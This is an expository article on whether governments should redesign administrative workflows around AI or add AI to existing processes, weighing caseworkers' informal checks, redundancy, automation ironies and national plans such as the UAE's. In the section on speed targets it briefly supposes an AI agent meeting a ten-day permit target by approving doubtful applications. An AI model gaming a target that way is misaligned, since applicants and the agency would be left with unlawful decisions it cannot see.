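# Building government workflows around AI from the start versus adding it to existing ones

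## How government decisions are processed and where people catch mistakes

Public agencies decide a huge number of small cases, such as who gets a benefit and how much, what tax a household owes, and whether a speeding driver pays a fine. Officials once handled each case by hand. Agencies then automated the record-keeping, later the arithmetic, and in many agencies the decision itself. Some agencies now use language models for part of the work.

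A government that wants machines to do more of this work can use greenfield design or retrofit. Greenfield design means designing a process on the assumption that a machine does the work, without carrying over steps from an earlier process. Retrofit means adding automation or AI to an existing process. The choice affects cost and speed, and it may also affect how many mistakes reach the public. Officials who work through files by hand correct things that nobody told them to look for, and a process designed without those officials may lose those corrections.

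A formal check is a correction step that the law requires or that designers have built into the system, such as a hearing, an appeal or a sample audit. An informal check is a correction that people make in the course of their work without being required to, such as phoning an employer about an odd figure. Unlike formal checks, which appear in statutes and flow charts, informal checks are usually not written down anywhere, so they are easy to drop by accident and hard to count afterwards.

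### One claim from application to appeal

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces a Dutch child benefit claim through the computers of several agencies. Caseworkers, the officials who handle individual cases, have largely disappeared from the process. Child benefit is a separate scheme from the childcare benefit behind the later Dutch scandal.

When a municipality registers a birth, the record passes through a national database to the Social Insurance Bank, which runs the scheme. The bank's software then prepares an application, and in a standard case the parents only have to verify it. This saves them from filling in a form, but it also means that nobody talks to them. A caseworker who meets an applicant in person may notice that she has misread a question or qualifies for something she never asked for. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens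 and Zouridis, 2002) recounts that officials who ran Dutch student grants in the days of paper sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing, or called the dean about their progress.

Next the agency gathers data, mostly from other organisations. It usually accepts the data without checking their substance and relies on citizens to report errors. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, for example, makes about nine million decisions a year on the income that determines sickness and parental benefits. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) found that old income details led to benefits being too low in around 40,000 cases a year. An outdated income figure looks the same as a current one, but someone who happens to know that the claimant has changed jobs can spot the error.

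The next stage is the calculation, and in 2014 software issued 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions. Civil servants handled the cases that the system had flagged as a possible fraud risk, and those with a foreign element for which the database held too little information. A person can judge at this stage whether the result is plausible, and the best recorded example comes from a company's accounts office. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, transcribed a clerk and her supervisor puzzling over an overdue invoice. Their records showed that eight items had arrived but that the company had paid for only two, while the supplier insisted that one last payment, for two more, would settle everything. The clerk noticed that an invoice already in the file was marked page two, and that the tax on it was wrong for the goods it listed. A missing first page would explain both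 the tax and the four unaccounted items, so the supervisor told her to phone the supplier and ask for it. The office's written procedure covered matching documents and auditing prices and tax, but not working out from a wrong total that a page was missing.

Agencies cannot look closely at everything, so software also selects cases for checks. The Dutch tax authority receives 11 million returns a year, and computers settle about 90 percent of them. Fraud-risk rules flag the rest for an official, who may see at once that a return has an innocent explanation. Staff see only the flagged returns, so nobody is in a position to notice mistakes in the other ten million or so.

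Claimants learn what the agency has decided from the notice, which gives them their first chance to object. A caseworker who reads it before it is sent may realise that the claimant won't understand it, or that it is going to an old address. For child benefit, there is often no notice to check. When a child turns 6 or 12, the entitlement changes in the background, and parents receive the decision only if they ask for it.

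Payment can trigger further decisions. The Social Insurance Bank passes its result to the body that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers then start preparing a separate application, so one wrong entry can spread to several agencies. Such errors can be hard to correct. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff could not delete the code for some decisions that the agency had withdrawn, and could only attach a note that the entry was inaccurate. If records suggest that a claimant was overpaid, the agency may demand the money back as a debt. A caseworker might notice that the debt is implausibly large for the person's earnings and call the employer before sending the letter. Robodebt in Australia and Michigan's unemployment fraud system both removed officers from this part of the process.

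The last check is the appeal, a formal check that happens only if the claimant files one. Under the traffic fine system that the Netherlands introduced in 1990, no official assessed a case until someone appealed, and appeals were rare. An appeals officer who keeps seeing the same odd error may also provide an informal check by mentioning it to the people who maintain the software.

### From the counter to the system designer

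The standard account of what officials do beyond the rules is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), an American book that predates most of this software. It applies the term street-level bureaucrats to public employees, such as police officers, teachers, judges and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do so. Lipsky argues that their decisions, routines and shortcuts together are the policy that citizens actually receive, whatever the legislature wrote.

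Managers cannot remove this discretion just by writing rules. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so long and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively. Many encounters are also too complicated to script. The public wants both impartial treatment and attention to special circumstances, and these demands conflict. Heavy caseloads also force officials to invent shortcuts.

This discretion produces both informal checks and favouritism. Rules in US veterans' hospitals prevented doctors from treating outpatients, except those due for admission. Once a new policy allowed outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, which suggests that doctors had been listing people as due for admission so they could treat them. In 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule meant to integrate its projects by removing staff discretion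 over assignments. Staff who wanted to protect their traditional clientele, elderly poor white tenants, stretched the exceptions for them and found their lost files, but not other people's. The informal checks an agency loses when it removes caseworkers have to be weighed against favouritism like that in Boston.

Bovens and Zouridis described how computers removed this discretion from large Dutch agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge every case, and computers at most record the data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that structures the assessment and proposes or produces the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and the remaining staff design systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

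The processing of student grants took all of these forms in turn. The officials who phoned the dean also gave a girl less money because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department once decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step required the agency to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officer in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in applicants' forms and the computer made the decisions. Ten years later, applicants were starting to enter their own data, and the typing jobs were disappearing too.

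The discretion had moved to the system designers, who must choose what a vague legal term means in code, which definition of income applies and which databases to connect. The administrative court rejected one such choice, about students' travel expenses. A caseworker exercises discretion with the file open, but a designer has to decide before any files arrive and so must anticipate the exceptions. If the designer misses one, the result is an atypical case, with facts that the system's rules or data did not provide for. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor might reduce a driver's fine if the driver could show that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this.

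Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in automation. Software is not influenced by things an official might notice, such as who came by car. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the system covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. That looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy, which keeps a person in place, may be the worst of the three types of bureaucracy from a constitutional point of view.

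Officials do not always accept the decisions their software produces. *Displacement as Regulation* (Raso, 2017) found that welfare caseworkers in Ontario had learned to enter clients' data in ways that made new software produce the decision they thought the client's needs and the law called for. Their colleagues knew about this, but managers, auditors and benefit recipients could not see it, so none of them could have told whether a caseworker was correcting a mistake or doing a client a favour.

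### Fixed rules, risk models and agents

The Dutch systems ran on rule-based automation, meaning software that applies fixed rules written by people. Pilving and Mikiver (2020), in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, give Estonian land-tax statements as a pure example, which requires no intelligence in the software. They count a decision as automated even if an official approves it at the end. The term "automated decision" is more useful if it covers only decisions with legal effect that are issued without an official acting on that case.

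People can inspect fixed rules, but the rules can still produce results nobody intended. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, imagine a rule that denies a benefit to anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months. Although the rule doesn't mention women, it may exclude those on maternity leave.

A risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that scores cases, usually to choose which ones are investigated. One in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a formula fitted to past child-welfare records. Experts can read that formula, but they can understand a more complex model only by testing how it behaves. Both kinds of model are built from past data, so their scores can reproduce past unfairness.

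An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out several steps of a task by itself. Estonia's Bürokratt, which started as a chatbot with hand-written rules, is moving in this direction as its developers add a language model that can query public databases to answer a citizen's question. Agents change Bovens and Zouridis's account because discretion no longer stops with the designer. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Read and Ignore* that an agent with a loosely worded instruction has to settle the same open cases as a caseworker, but without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge.

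Researchers mix up these technologies often enough to mislead readers. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 31 percent motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41 percent drew broader conclusions than the studied system supported. Treating Robodebt or Michigan as a failure of modern AI makes the same mistake. Most of the well-known failures involved systems that ran on fixed rules, so applying their lessons to risk models or agents requires further argument.

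### Two questions that often merge

Whether an agency designed a process around automation from the start is a separate question from whether an official handles each case. In the Netherlands, the student grants agency automated an existing process piece by piece over decades, while traffic fines got a new legal basis and a new information system together in 1990. Both ended up with no official involved in routine cases.

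| | An official acts on each case | No official acts on routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrofit** | Dutch student grants in the early 1980s, when an officer accepted or rejected the computer's proposal | Dutch student grants after 1986, when the computer decided and an official assessed only objections |
| **Greenfield design** | A new process in which software prepares every file and an official must approve each decision | Dutch traffic fines after 1990, when cameras and computers produced the fine and an official assessed only appeals |

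The entry for greenfield design with an official describes a possible arrangement, while the other three are historical. Later sections place Robodebt, Michigan's system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Estonia's register-based decisions in the same table. The rows are not clearly separated, because a new system starts to age at once. For example, the Dutch child benefit and income tax software had been added to so many times that even IT experts could not isolate its decision rules.

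Even when no official handles a case, someone is still responsible for checking the decisions. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits. It found the decisions effective and efficient, but the agencies' control and follow-up inadequate.

In the United States, whether to keep a person in each case is unsettled and depends partly on staffing. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*), although a member of Congress said that some employees were getting incorrect information from the claims technology. At the Agriculture Department, an IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026,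 *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Cuts can also remove the checks in the left-hand column without anyone redesigning the workflow, if the remaining officials have time to approve a file but not to phone anyone about it.

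## The case for redesigning the process around AI

Most governments that adopt AI use it to speed up work they already do. US federal agencies listed nearly 1,800 uses of AI in 2024. The National Academy of Public Administration observes that much of the thinking about AI in government is about doing today's work better, through faster permits, automatic data entry and quicker answers to citizens. Advocates of greenfield design, drawing on an argument from business that predates modern AI, think this wastes most of what the technology offers.

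### Where the time goes

The management consultant Michael Hammer gave the argument its best-known form in *Reengineering Work* (1990). He complained that companies had spent heavily on computers and gained little because they used them to "mechanize old ways of doing business". One insurer estimated that staff worked on an application for only 17 minutes of the 22 days it spent in process. Using a computer to halve those 17 minutes would have barely shortened the customer's wait.

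In the early 1980s, Ford's accounts payable department in North America employed more than 500 people. Before paying a supplier, staff compared 14 items of data across the purchase order, the record of received goods and the invoice, and they spent most of their time on mismatches. Managers hoped that new computer systems would cut the staff by 20 percent, but then they learned that Mazda, a smaller company, had five people in accounts payable.

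So Ford stopped using invoices. The purchasing department entered each order in a database, and a clerk at the receiving dock checked deliveries against it. If a delivery matched an order, the clerk accepted it and the computer prepared the payment. If not, the clerk sent the goods back. Ford cut the staff by 75 percent where it introduced this process.

Ford's clerks had been doing the same kind of work as the clerk in Suchman's study who tracked down a missing invoice page. Hammer blamed the process for such puzzles, because Ford had kept the same information in three places and people had to sort out the contradictions. He wanted designers to prevent the contradictions and build the remaining controls into the process, as Ford did at the dock. His argument is a serious answer to the worry about losing informal checks, since some of them only repair damage that the old process causes. But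 Ford could enforce a strict rule at the dock because a supplier whose goods are returned will soon ask why, while a claimant may not understand why an application was returned, or may need the money that week.

A process designed from scratch can still keep a person in charge of each case. Mutual Benefit Life, another insurer, used to pass an application through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, which typically took 5 to 25 days. After the redesign, one case manager handled the whole application with the help of an expert system, and called in a senior underwriter or a doctor for hard cases. The average time fell to between two and five days, and case managers could handle more than twice as many new applications. Hammer ran a consulting firm and picked companies where redesign had worked, but he also called re-engineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain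 result".

The same reasoning applies to government permits. Suppose a building permit takes 30 working days. The file waits 12 days for an officer, 10 days while the applicant finds missing documents, and 7 days for comments from other departments. The officer works on it for five hours and spends two of them drafting the decision. If AI writes the draft and nothing else changes, the applicant gets the permit two hours sooner, a saving of less than 1 percent. If the agency instead takes the documents from its own registers and an AI agent handles routine files as they arrive, the applicant gets the permit 22 days sooner.

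That comparison somewhat understates the drafting tool's benefit, because handling each file faster also shortens the queue. In the simplest textbook model, with one officer and files that arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the handling time, where *u* is the share of time the officer is busy. If the officer is busy 95 percent of the time and needs five hours per file, the average wait is 19 × 5 = 95 hours, or about 12 working days. With AI drafting, each file takes three hours, the officer is busy only 57 percent of the time, and the wait falls to about four hours. But if the agency cuts staff until the remaining officers are again busy 95 percent of the time, the wait rises to 57 hours.

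| | Queue | Document requests | Other departments | Officer's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 12 days | 10 days | 7 days | 5 hours | About 30 days |
| **AI drafts, queue unchanged** | 12 days | 10 days | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 hours less |
| **AI drafts, agency keeps its staff** | Half a day | 10 days | 7 days | 3 hours | About 18 days |
| **AI drafts, agency cuts staff** | 7 days | 10 days | 7 days | 3 hours | 24 to 25 days |
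| **Redesigned process, routine file** | None | None | 7 days | None | About 7 days |

Redesign is still clearly better in this example, mainly because no drafting tool can shorten the wait for documents. But an officer also talks to the applicant when requesting documents, and may learn then that the plan shows the wrong boundary.

### Why a better tool may change little

Factory owners had a similar experience with electric motors. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked for a precedent for computers' small effect on productivity. In 1899, 18 years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in US factories, and they took about two more decades to pass 50 percent. Many owners at first used a motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The old equipment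 often stayed in place unused, so the factory had more capital without much more output.

The larger gains came when engineers put a motor on every machine, a shift that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates to between 1880 and 1930. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. US manufacturing productivity, measured against labour and capital together, grew about five percentage points faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked about half of that increase to the growth in motor capacity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also traces the surge to a new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

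To advocates of redesign, adding an AI drafting tool to an old claims process is like attaching an electric motor to the old shafts of a steam-powered factory. Factory owners put off redesign because it made no sense to scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked, and the best electric factories appeared first in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway. David expected computers to face even more inertia, because a firm's procedures, unlike its buildings, never wear out. The inertia seems stronger still in a government agency, which has no competitor to force it to change. The analogy is weaker on quality, because a factory owner sees bad output in returned goods, while an agency may never find out that it wrongly refused someone's claim.

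Three economists turned the idea into a formal model. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, consider an organisation that makes two decisions. The first must fit the outside world, such as which product a retailer recommends to a customer. The second must fit the first, such as what the retailer keeps in stock. The organisation's return is

*R* = *m*(α*F* + γ*M*) + (1 − *m*)β*FM*

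where *F* is 1 if the first decision is right and *M* is 1 if the second matches it, and each is otherwise 0. The number *m* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independent the two decisions are. If they are fully independent, a right first decision earns α and a matching second decision earns γ, whatever happens to the other. If they are fully interdependent, the organisation earns β, which is larger than α and γ together, but only when both succeed.

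Without AI, the person making the first decision always picks the likeliest option, which is right with probability ρ. The second person can match that choice without asking. AI then reveals the right option every time, so the first choice starts to vary, and the second person no longer knows what to match unless the two communicate. The effect is easy to see with made-up values of α = 3, γ = 2, β = 8 and ρ = 0.5:

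| | No AI | AI for the first decision only | AI, and the two communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully independent decisions** | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Fully interdependent decisions** | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In the interdependent organisation, AI brings no benefit until the organisation changes around it, and then the benefit is larger than in any other type of organisation. For example, a building authority would gain nothing from using AI to find the riskiest sites if its inspectors kept to a fixed schedule.

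The model assumes that the AI is always right, which matters for public decisions. When the first decision is wrong, the independent organisation still earns γ from the second, but the interdependent one earns nothing. Agrawal and colleagues note that tight coupling makes an organisation more sensitive to mistakes in one area. In an agency, loose coupling between steps may also let a later official notice an earlier official's mistake.

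*To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change* explains a distinction the same economists make in their book *Power and Prediction*. A point solution improves one existing procedure, while a system solution also changes the procedures that depend on it. In the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, Goldfarb says that a point solution usually gives you at best "what you've always done, but a little bit better". However, VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential* quotes the three economists as seeing many more opportunities for point solutions.

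System-wide change also takes years and can fail. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reviews research on US hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Savings took several years to appear, and hospitals with few health IT workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later, with little benefit. A small municipality that redesigns its permit office could easily end up in the same position.

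### Agents and the people whom the current process fails

Earlier redesigns were limited by conventional software, which needs tidy data and fixed rules, so people still had to handle cases with scanned letters or unclear facts. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents can remove much of this limit. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, was chief information officer of Estonia, whose register-based services advocates often cite as a model. The Global Government Technology Centre Berlin published the first version in May 2025. A longer version with more than 20 contributors followed in October, according to a trade summary by ComplexDiscovery.

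Ilves and his co-authors say that governments have mostly copied paper processes onto screens, which they call "PDFication". *Learning as infrastructure* (Ballesteros, 2025) makes the same complaint about early e-government. Because agents can read handwritten notes, old databases and free-text case files, an agency would not have to clean up all its data first. It could also give an agent a result to achieve instead of a list of steps. One example in the white paper is an agent that must approve 90 percent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another processes routine benefit claims with over 97 percent accuracy and explains each decision in plain language. Civil servants would set the targets, supervise the agents and deal with the most complex or novel cases.

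The authors ask when a human in the loop becomes "an unnecessary overhead", and whether agencies in some fields should have to justify insisting on human review. They also ask whether the right to deal with a human should be absolute, or should come with a longer wait or a cost to prevent overuse, but they leave these questions open. The answers depend largely on whether an AI agent can tell which cases to pass to a human. An outdated income figure, for example, gives it no obvious reason to do so.

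The permit and benefit figures are targets for hypothetical agents, not results. The first version of the white paper says that there is no playbook for this, that even the most advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment, and that many AI projects "as done today, are bound to fail". It does not address AI safety or ethics. According to ComplexDiscovery, the October version adds a framework for governing agents, with audit trails and clear routes to human oversight.

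The moral argument for redesign is that existing processes hurt people too, partly by being slow. Ilves and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 94 percent of UK civil servants reported inefficient processes. The software company Appian published the survey under a headline about 30.6 million hours of extra work a week across the UK public sector. Appian sells process automation, so it benefits from such findings, and staff complaints don't measure how long claimants wait. Still, someone who waits a month for a correct benefit decision may fall behind on rent in the meantime.

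Officials also treat similar people differently, as Boston's housing staff did. The white paper argues that agents can apply rules more consistently, and that a full log of their decisions leaves less room for corruption.

Other people get too little, such as the Swedes whose benefits are based on old income details, and some never apply. A caseworker cannot informally help someone who has never contacted the agency, but software that identifies who probably qualifies can contact them first. The white paper gives the example of a single mother without citizenship who gives birth away from her home jurisdiction, has insecure housing and needs urgent medical care. Existing digital services for new parents do not fit her situation, so she has to deal with each office separately. The paper proposes an agent that would bring together the services she needs.

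A strength of the case for redesign is that the comparison is with the offices people actually deal with, including their queues, rather than with an ideal caseworker who has time for everyone. A former Ukrainian deputy minister goes further in Friends of Europe's *The agentic state*, saying that agentic AI forces governments to ask "whether existing processes should exist at all". However, some of the gains do not require an AI agent. Dutch child benefit, for example, already reaches new parents through fixed rules alone.

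### The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan

The largest current attempt is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would move 50 percent of its sectors, services and processes to agentic AI within two years. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that in late November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the move and endorsed FedAI, a platform where government bodies can obtain AI models and share the tools they build. The first 17 partners joined within days.

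The strategy sets these targets:

- train 80,000 federal employees in AI
- cut the time needed to complete government operations and develop strategies by at least 50 percent
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 percent
- run at least 90 percent of agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure

It is unclear how much of the UAE's plan will involve designing services around AI from the start. In *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, Ata describes the goal as moving half of operations, procedures and services to models "supported by Agentic AI". That wording might cover both a caseworker who uses an agent to summarise files and a service with no caseworker. The nine companies will also help run courses meant to teach employees to use agents in their daily work, which sounds closer to adding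 AI to existing processes.

Little has been published about human review. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on the part of the project that covers strategy, policy and government performance. The news agency ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) that the guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", and that officials discussed how to classify tasks. Neither that report nor the November coverage explains which decisions an official must approve, how much time the official will have for each, or whether a person who is refused can ask for a human to review the decision. Classifying tasks could settle the first point, but the reports do not describe the categories.

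The emirate of Abu Dhabi has its own goal of becoming the world's first AI-native government. Gulf News has reported that the emirate launched an initiative with OpenAI to speed up public services and is making its government rules readable by AI. Machine-readable rules suit processes designed from scratch because software can apply them without an official to interpret the text.

The clearest statements about oversight in Abu Dhabi come from Deloitte, a contractor that has presented AI tools built on the emirate's common digital platform. Al Hammadi interviewed two Deloitte partners for *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*. One of them, Mike Horseman, said the main opportunity lies in redesigning services around people's needs. He also said that agents should have only as much independence as a task requires, and that higher-risk decisions should stay under meaningful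 human oversight. This is Deloitte's advice and does not commit the government.

### Targets for speed and targets for accuracy

Measures of speed and cost do not show how many decisions were wrong. Ilves and colleagues suggest several measures for an agentic government, including the time a service takes, cost per transaction, public trust, and the delay before a new law takes full effect. Their examples do not include the rate of wrong decisions. An agent that has to approve 90 percent of permits within ten days can meet its target by approving doubtful applications on the ninth day. The agency will know immediately how long each approval took, but it may not discover for years that a permit broke the zoning rules.

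Some of the advocates' targets do cover accuracy, but the 97 percent target for benefit claims would still leave many people with a wrong decision. Sweden makes nine million income decisions a year, so a 3 percent error rate there would mean 270,000 mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how accurate the present process is, who bears the errors, and how serious they are, since a wrong payment of ten euros and a wrong accusation of fraud count the same in an accuracy rate.

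The Emirates' target of a 90 percent improvement in accuracy is hard to interpret because the coverage gives no baseline. If 60 percent of outputs are accurate now, that improvement would raise the figure to an impossible 114 percent. The target makes more sense as a cut in errors, say from 5 percent of decisions to 0.5 percent, but then someone has to measure the old process's error rate before it is replaced.

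Caseworkers' corrections are hard to count. If caseworkers quietly fix one file in twenty before a decision goes out, the agency's records will show few wrong decisions and no sign of the fixes. Managers may then conclude that the forms and data are good enough for a machine to use alone. To check this, they would have to ask caseworkers to note every correction for a few months before the redesign, including the phone calls that nobody required them to make.

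## The case for adding AI and keeping the existing process

Even a careful count of caseworkers' corrections would miss some, because someone who has handled the same kind of file for twenty years may not notice that she is correcting anything. The case for adding AI to an existing process starts from this problem. If nobody can list everything people do in a process, it may be safer to keep the people, give them better tools and change one step at a time. Most of the supporting arguments predate today's AI by decades.

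### Why duplication can be useful

The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by describing an emergency landing. His plane had a faulty rudder, and the pilot later told him that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are redundant, meaning they have spare ways of doing the same job.

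Administrative reformers usually want an organisation whose units fit together exactly, and they expect this to make it perfectly reliable. Landau describes this ideal in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022). The blog illustrates the danger with a process of 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time. If every step has to work, the process succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. Backups make a process more reliable. If one check misses 40 percent of errors, two independent checks of the same quality miss 16 percent, and three miss about 6 percent.

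The same arithmetic applies to a benefits office. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it decides 100,000 cases and initially gets 2 percent of them wrong. Caseworkers catch 60 percent of these errors, and appeals fix 30 percent of the rest.

| | Initial errors | Caseworkers catch | Appeals fix | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With caseworkers** | 2,000 | 1,200 | 240 | 560 |
| **Without caseworkers** | 2,000 | 0 | 600 | 1,400 |
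| **With hurried caseworkers, who catch 20 percent** | 2,000 | 400 | 480 | 1,120 |
| **Without caseworkers, but with fewer initial errors** | 800 | 0 | 240 | 560 |

Removing the caseworkers leaves two and a half times as many people with a wrong decision. The gap would be smaller if caseworkers mostly catch obvious errors, which claimants might also spot. If appeals fixed half of the 1,200 errors that caseworkers would have caught, 1,160 errors would remain instead of 1,400. A new process could also match the old one if it made only 800 errors, as advocates of greenfield design hope. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that caseworkers catch 60 percent of errors. A later section compares that figure with studies of real officials.

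Backups help much less when they fail together. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), Doran notes that the engineering argument for backups assumes that parts fail independently. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 near Jakarta, although the aircraft could fly fairly safely on one. Similarly, an outdated income register can mislead both the caseworker and the appeals officer if they rely on it. Phoning the employer is a better check than rereading the file because the employer is a separate source.

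Doran also reports that most academic writing treats redundancy as waste to be reduced. US auditors once counted 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality, and Landau's argument does not show that each additional programme was worth its cost.

Landau also claims that duplication reveals mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". Hammer wanted designers to prevent contradictions between records, as Ford did by abolishing the invoice. In Landau's view, an organisation learns from such contradictions that one of its records is wrong. Ford still compared the order with the delivery, so it kept some of this protection.

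Detection matters most when a rule is wrong, because the same mistake recurs in every case the rule covers. Suppose a faulty rule affects 500 cases, and in each case there is only a 1 percent chance that a caseworker notices and reports the fault. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. Even fairly inattentive caseworkers would almost certainly expose the fault, while a system without them could apply the rule 500 times before anyone in the agency looked at a result.

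This calculation assumes that the reports are independent and reach someone who acts on them, but either assumption could be wrong. If there is a 20 percent chance that training has convinced the whole office that the rule is correct, there is at least a 20 percent chance that nobody reports the error, however many cases come in. Managers can also ignore reports, as they did with staff warnings about Robodebt.

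### What written plans omit

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott studied large state schemes such as Soviet collectivisation, forced resettlement in Tanzania and the planned city of Brasília. He argues that formal order is always to some degree "parasitic on informal processes" that it does not recognise and cannot create by itself. As everyday evidence, he cites the work-to-rule strike, in which employees slow or stop production just by following every rule. During a long dispute at the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing these were less efficient than the methods they had worked out on the job.

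Scott calls this know-how mētis, a Greek word for practical skill that comes only from experience. A ship's captain hands over to a local pilot near a port because the pilot knows its currents, sandbars and traffic. A caseworker may similarly know that the town's cannery pays most of a year's wages in one season, so a claimant's high income in August is a poor guide to their income in March.

People often cannot put such knowledge into words. Scott describes an experiment in which the philosopher Charles Peirce had people lift two weights and judge which was heavier. With long practice they could distinguish very small differences but could not say what they were sensing.

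This is a serious problem for greenfield design because a designer can build a check into a new process only if someone can describe it. Designers usually rely on manuals, records and interviews, but manuals and records tend to leave out informal checks. In interviews, officials may be unable to explain why a file looked odd, and some have reasons to keep quiet, like the Ontario caseworkers whose workarounds were invisible to managers. A new process will therefore probably lose some checks, and nobody will know which ones. A retrofit can keep them even if nobody in charge knows they exist.

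Designers can reduce the problem by watching people work, as Suchman did in the accounts office. They can also train a model on past decisions, which may capture patterns that no official could state. But if a caseworker corrected a figure after a phone call she never recorded, the training data will contain the new figure but not how she learned the original was wrong.

Scott's argument applies more to some jobs than others. He contrasts Red Adair, who had to improvise at each oil-well fire he put out, with a minor clerk whose repetitive work can often be planned down to the smallest detail. Confirming a child's date of birth is like the clerk's work, while assessing a claimant with irregular earnings, a recent separation and missing documents is more like Adair's.

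Scott also says he does not oppose all planning. The disasters he studied required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it, and most benefit agencies in democracies do not operate under those conditions. He also accepts that practical knowledge is often tied to domination and exclusion, as it was in Boston's housing authority.

### Skills that fade without use

Ilves and colleagues want civil servants to supervise AI agents and handle the hardest cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a similar division of labour caused trouble in process plants and on flight decks. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as possible, then leave the operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

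Operators lose the ability to do this because they no longer do the ordinary work. People develop knowledge of a plant through use and feedback, and they recall it less easily if they rarely need it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Watching the machine doesn't keep operators alert either, and Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An official who has just approved 200 correct files may likewise pay little attention to the next one.

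Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in a redesigned agency. The new process may work well for years because former caseworkers handle its exceptions, then get worse as they retire and people who have never processed an ordinary claim replace them. A successful two-year pilot would not reveal this decline. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

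Unlike plant operators, who may have seconds to prevent an accident, benefit officials usually have days to study a file. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. Losing knowledge is therefore a bigger concern for agencies than slow reactions.

Her paper also gives reasons to be careful with AI assistants. She warned that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. She also suspected that operators might learn little about the plant from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. Similarly, an official who reads an AI summary of a 60-page case file saves an hour but may never build up a picture of the household.

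So officials may lose their skills even if they keep their jobs. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift. An agency could similarly have every official handle a few complete files a week without the assistant, or have the assistant comment only after the official has recorded an opinion.

### Officials who can refuse an order

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to value human officials. It argues that states serve people's interests partly because they need people to run them. Officials apply laws with some judgement, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI takes over these jobs, a government needs less cooperation from its citizens, even if services become more efficient and petty corruption declines.

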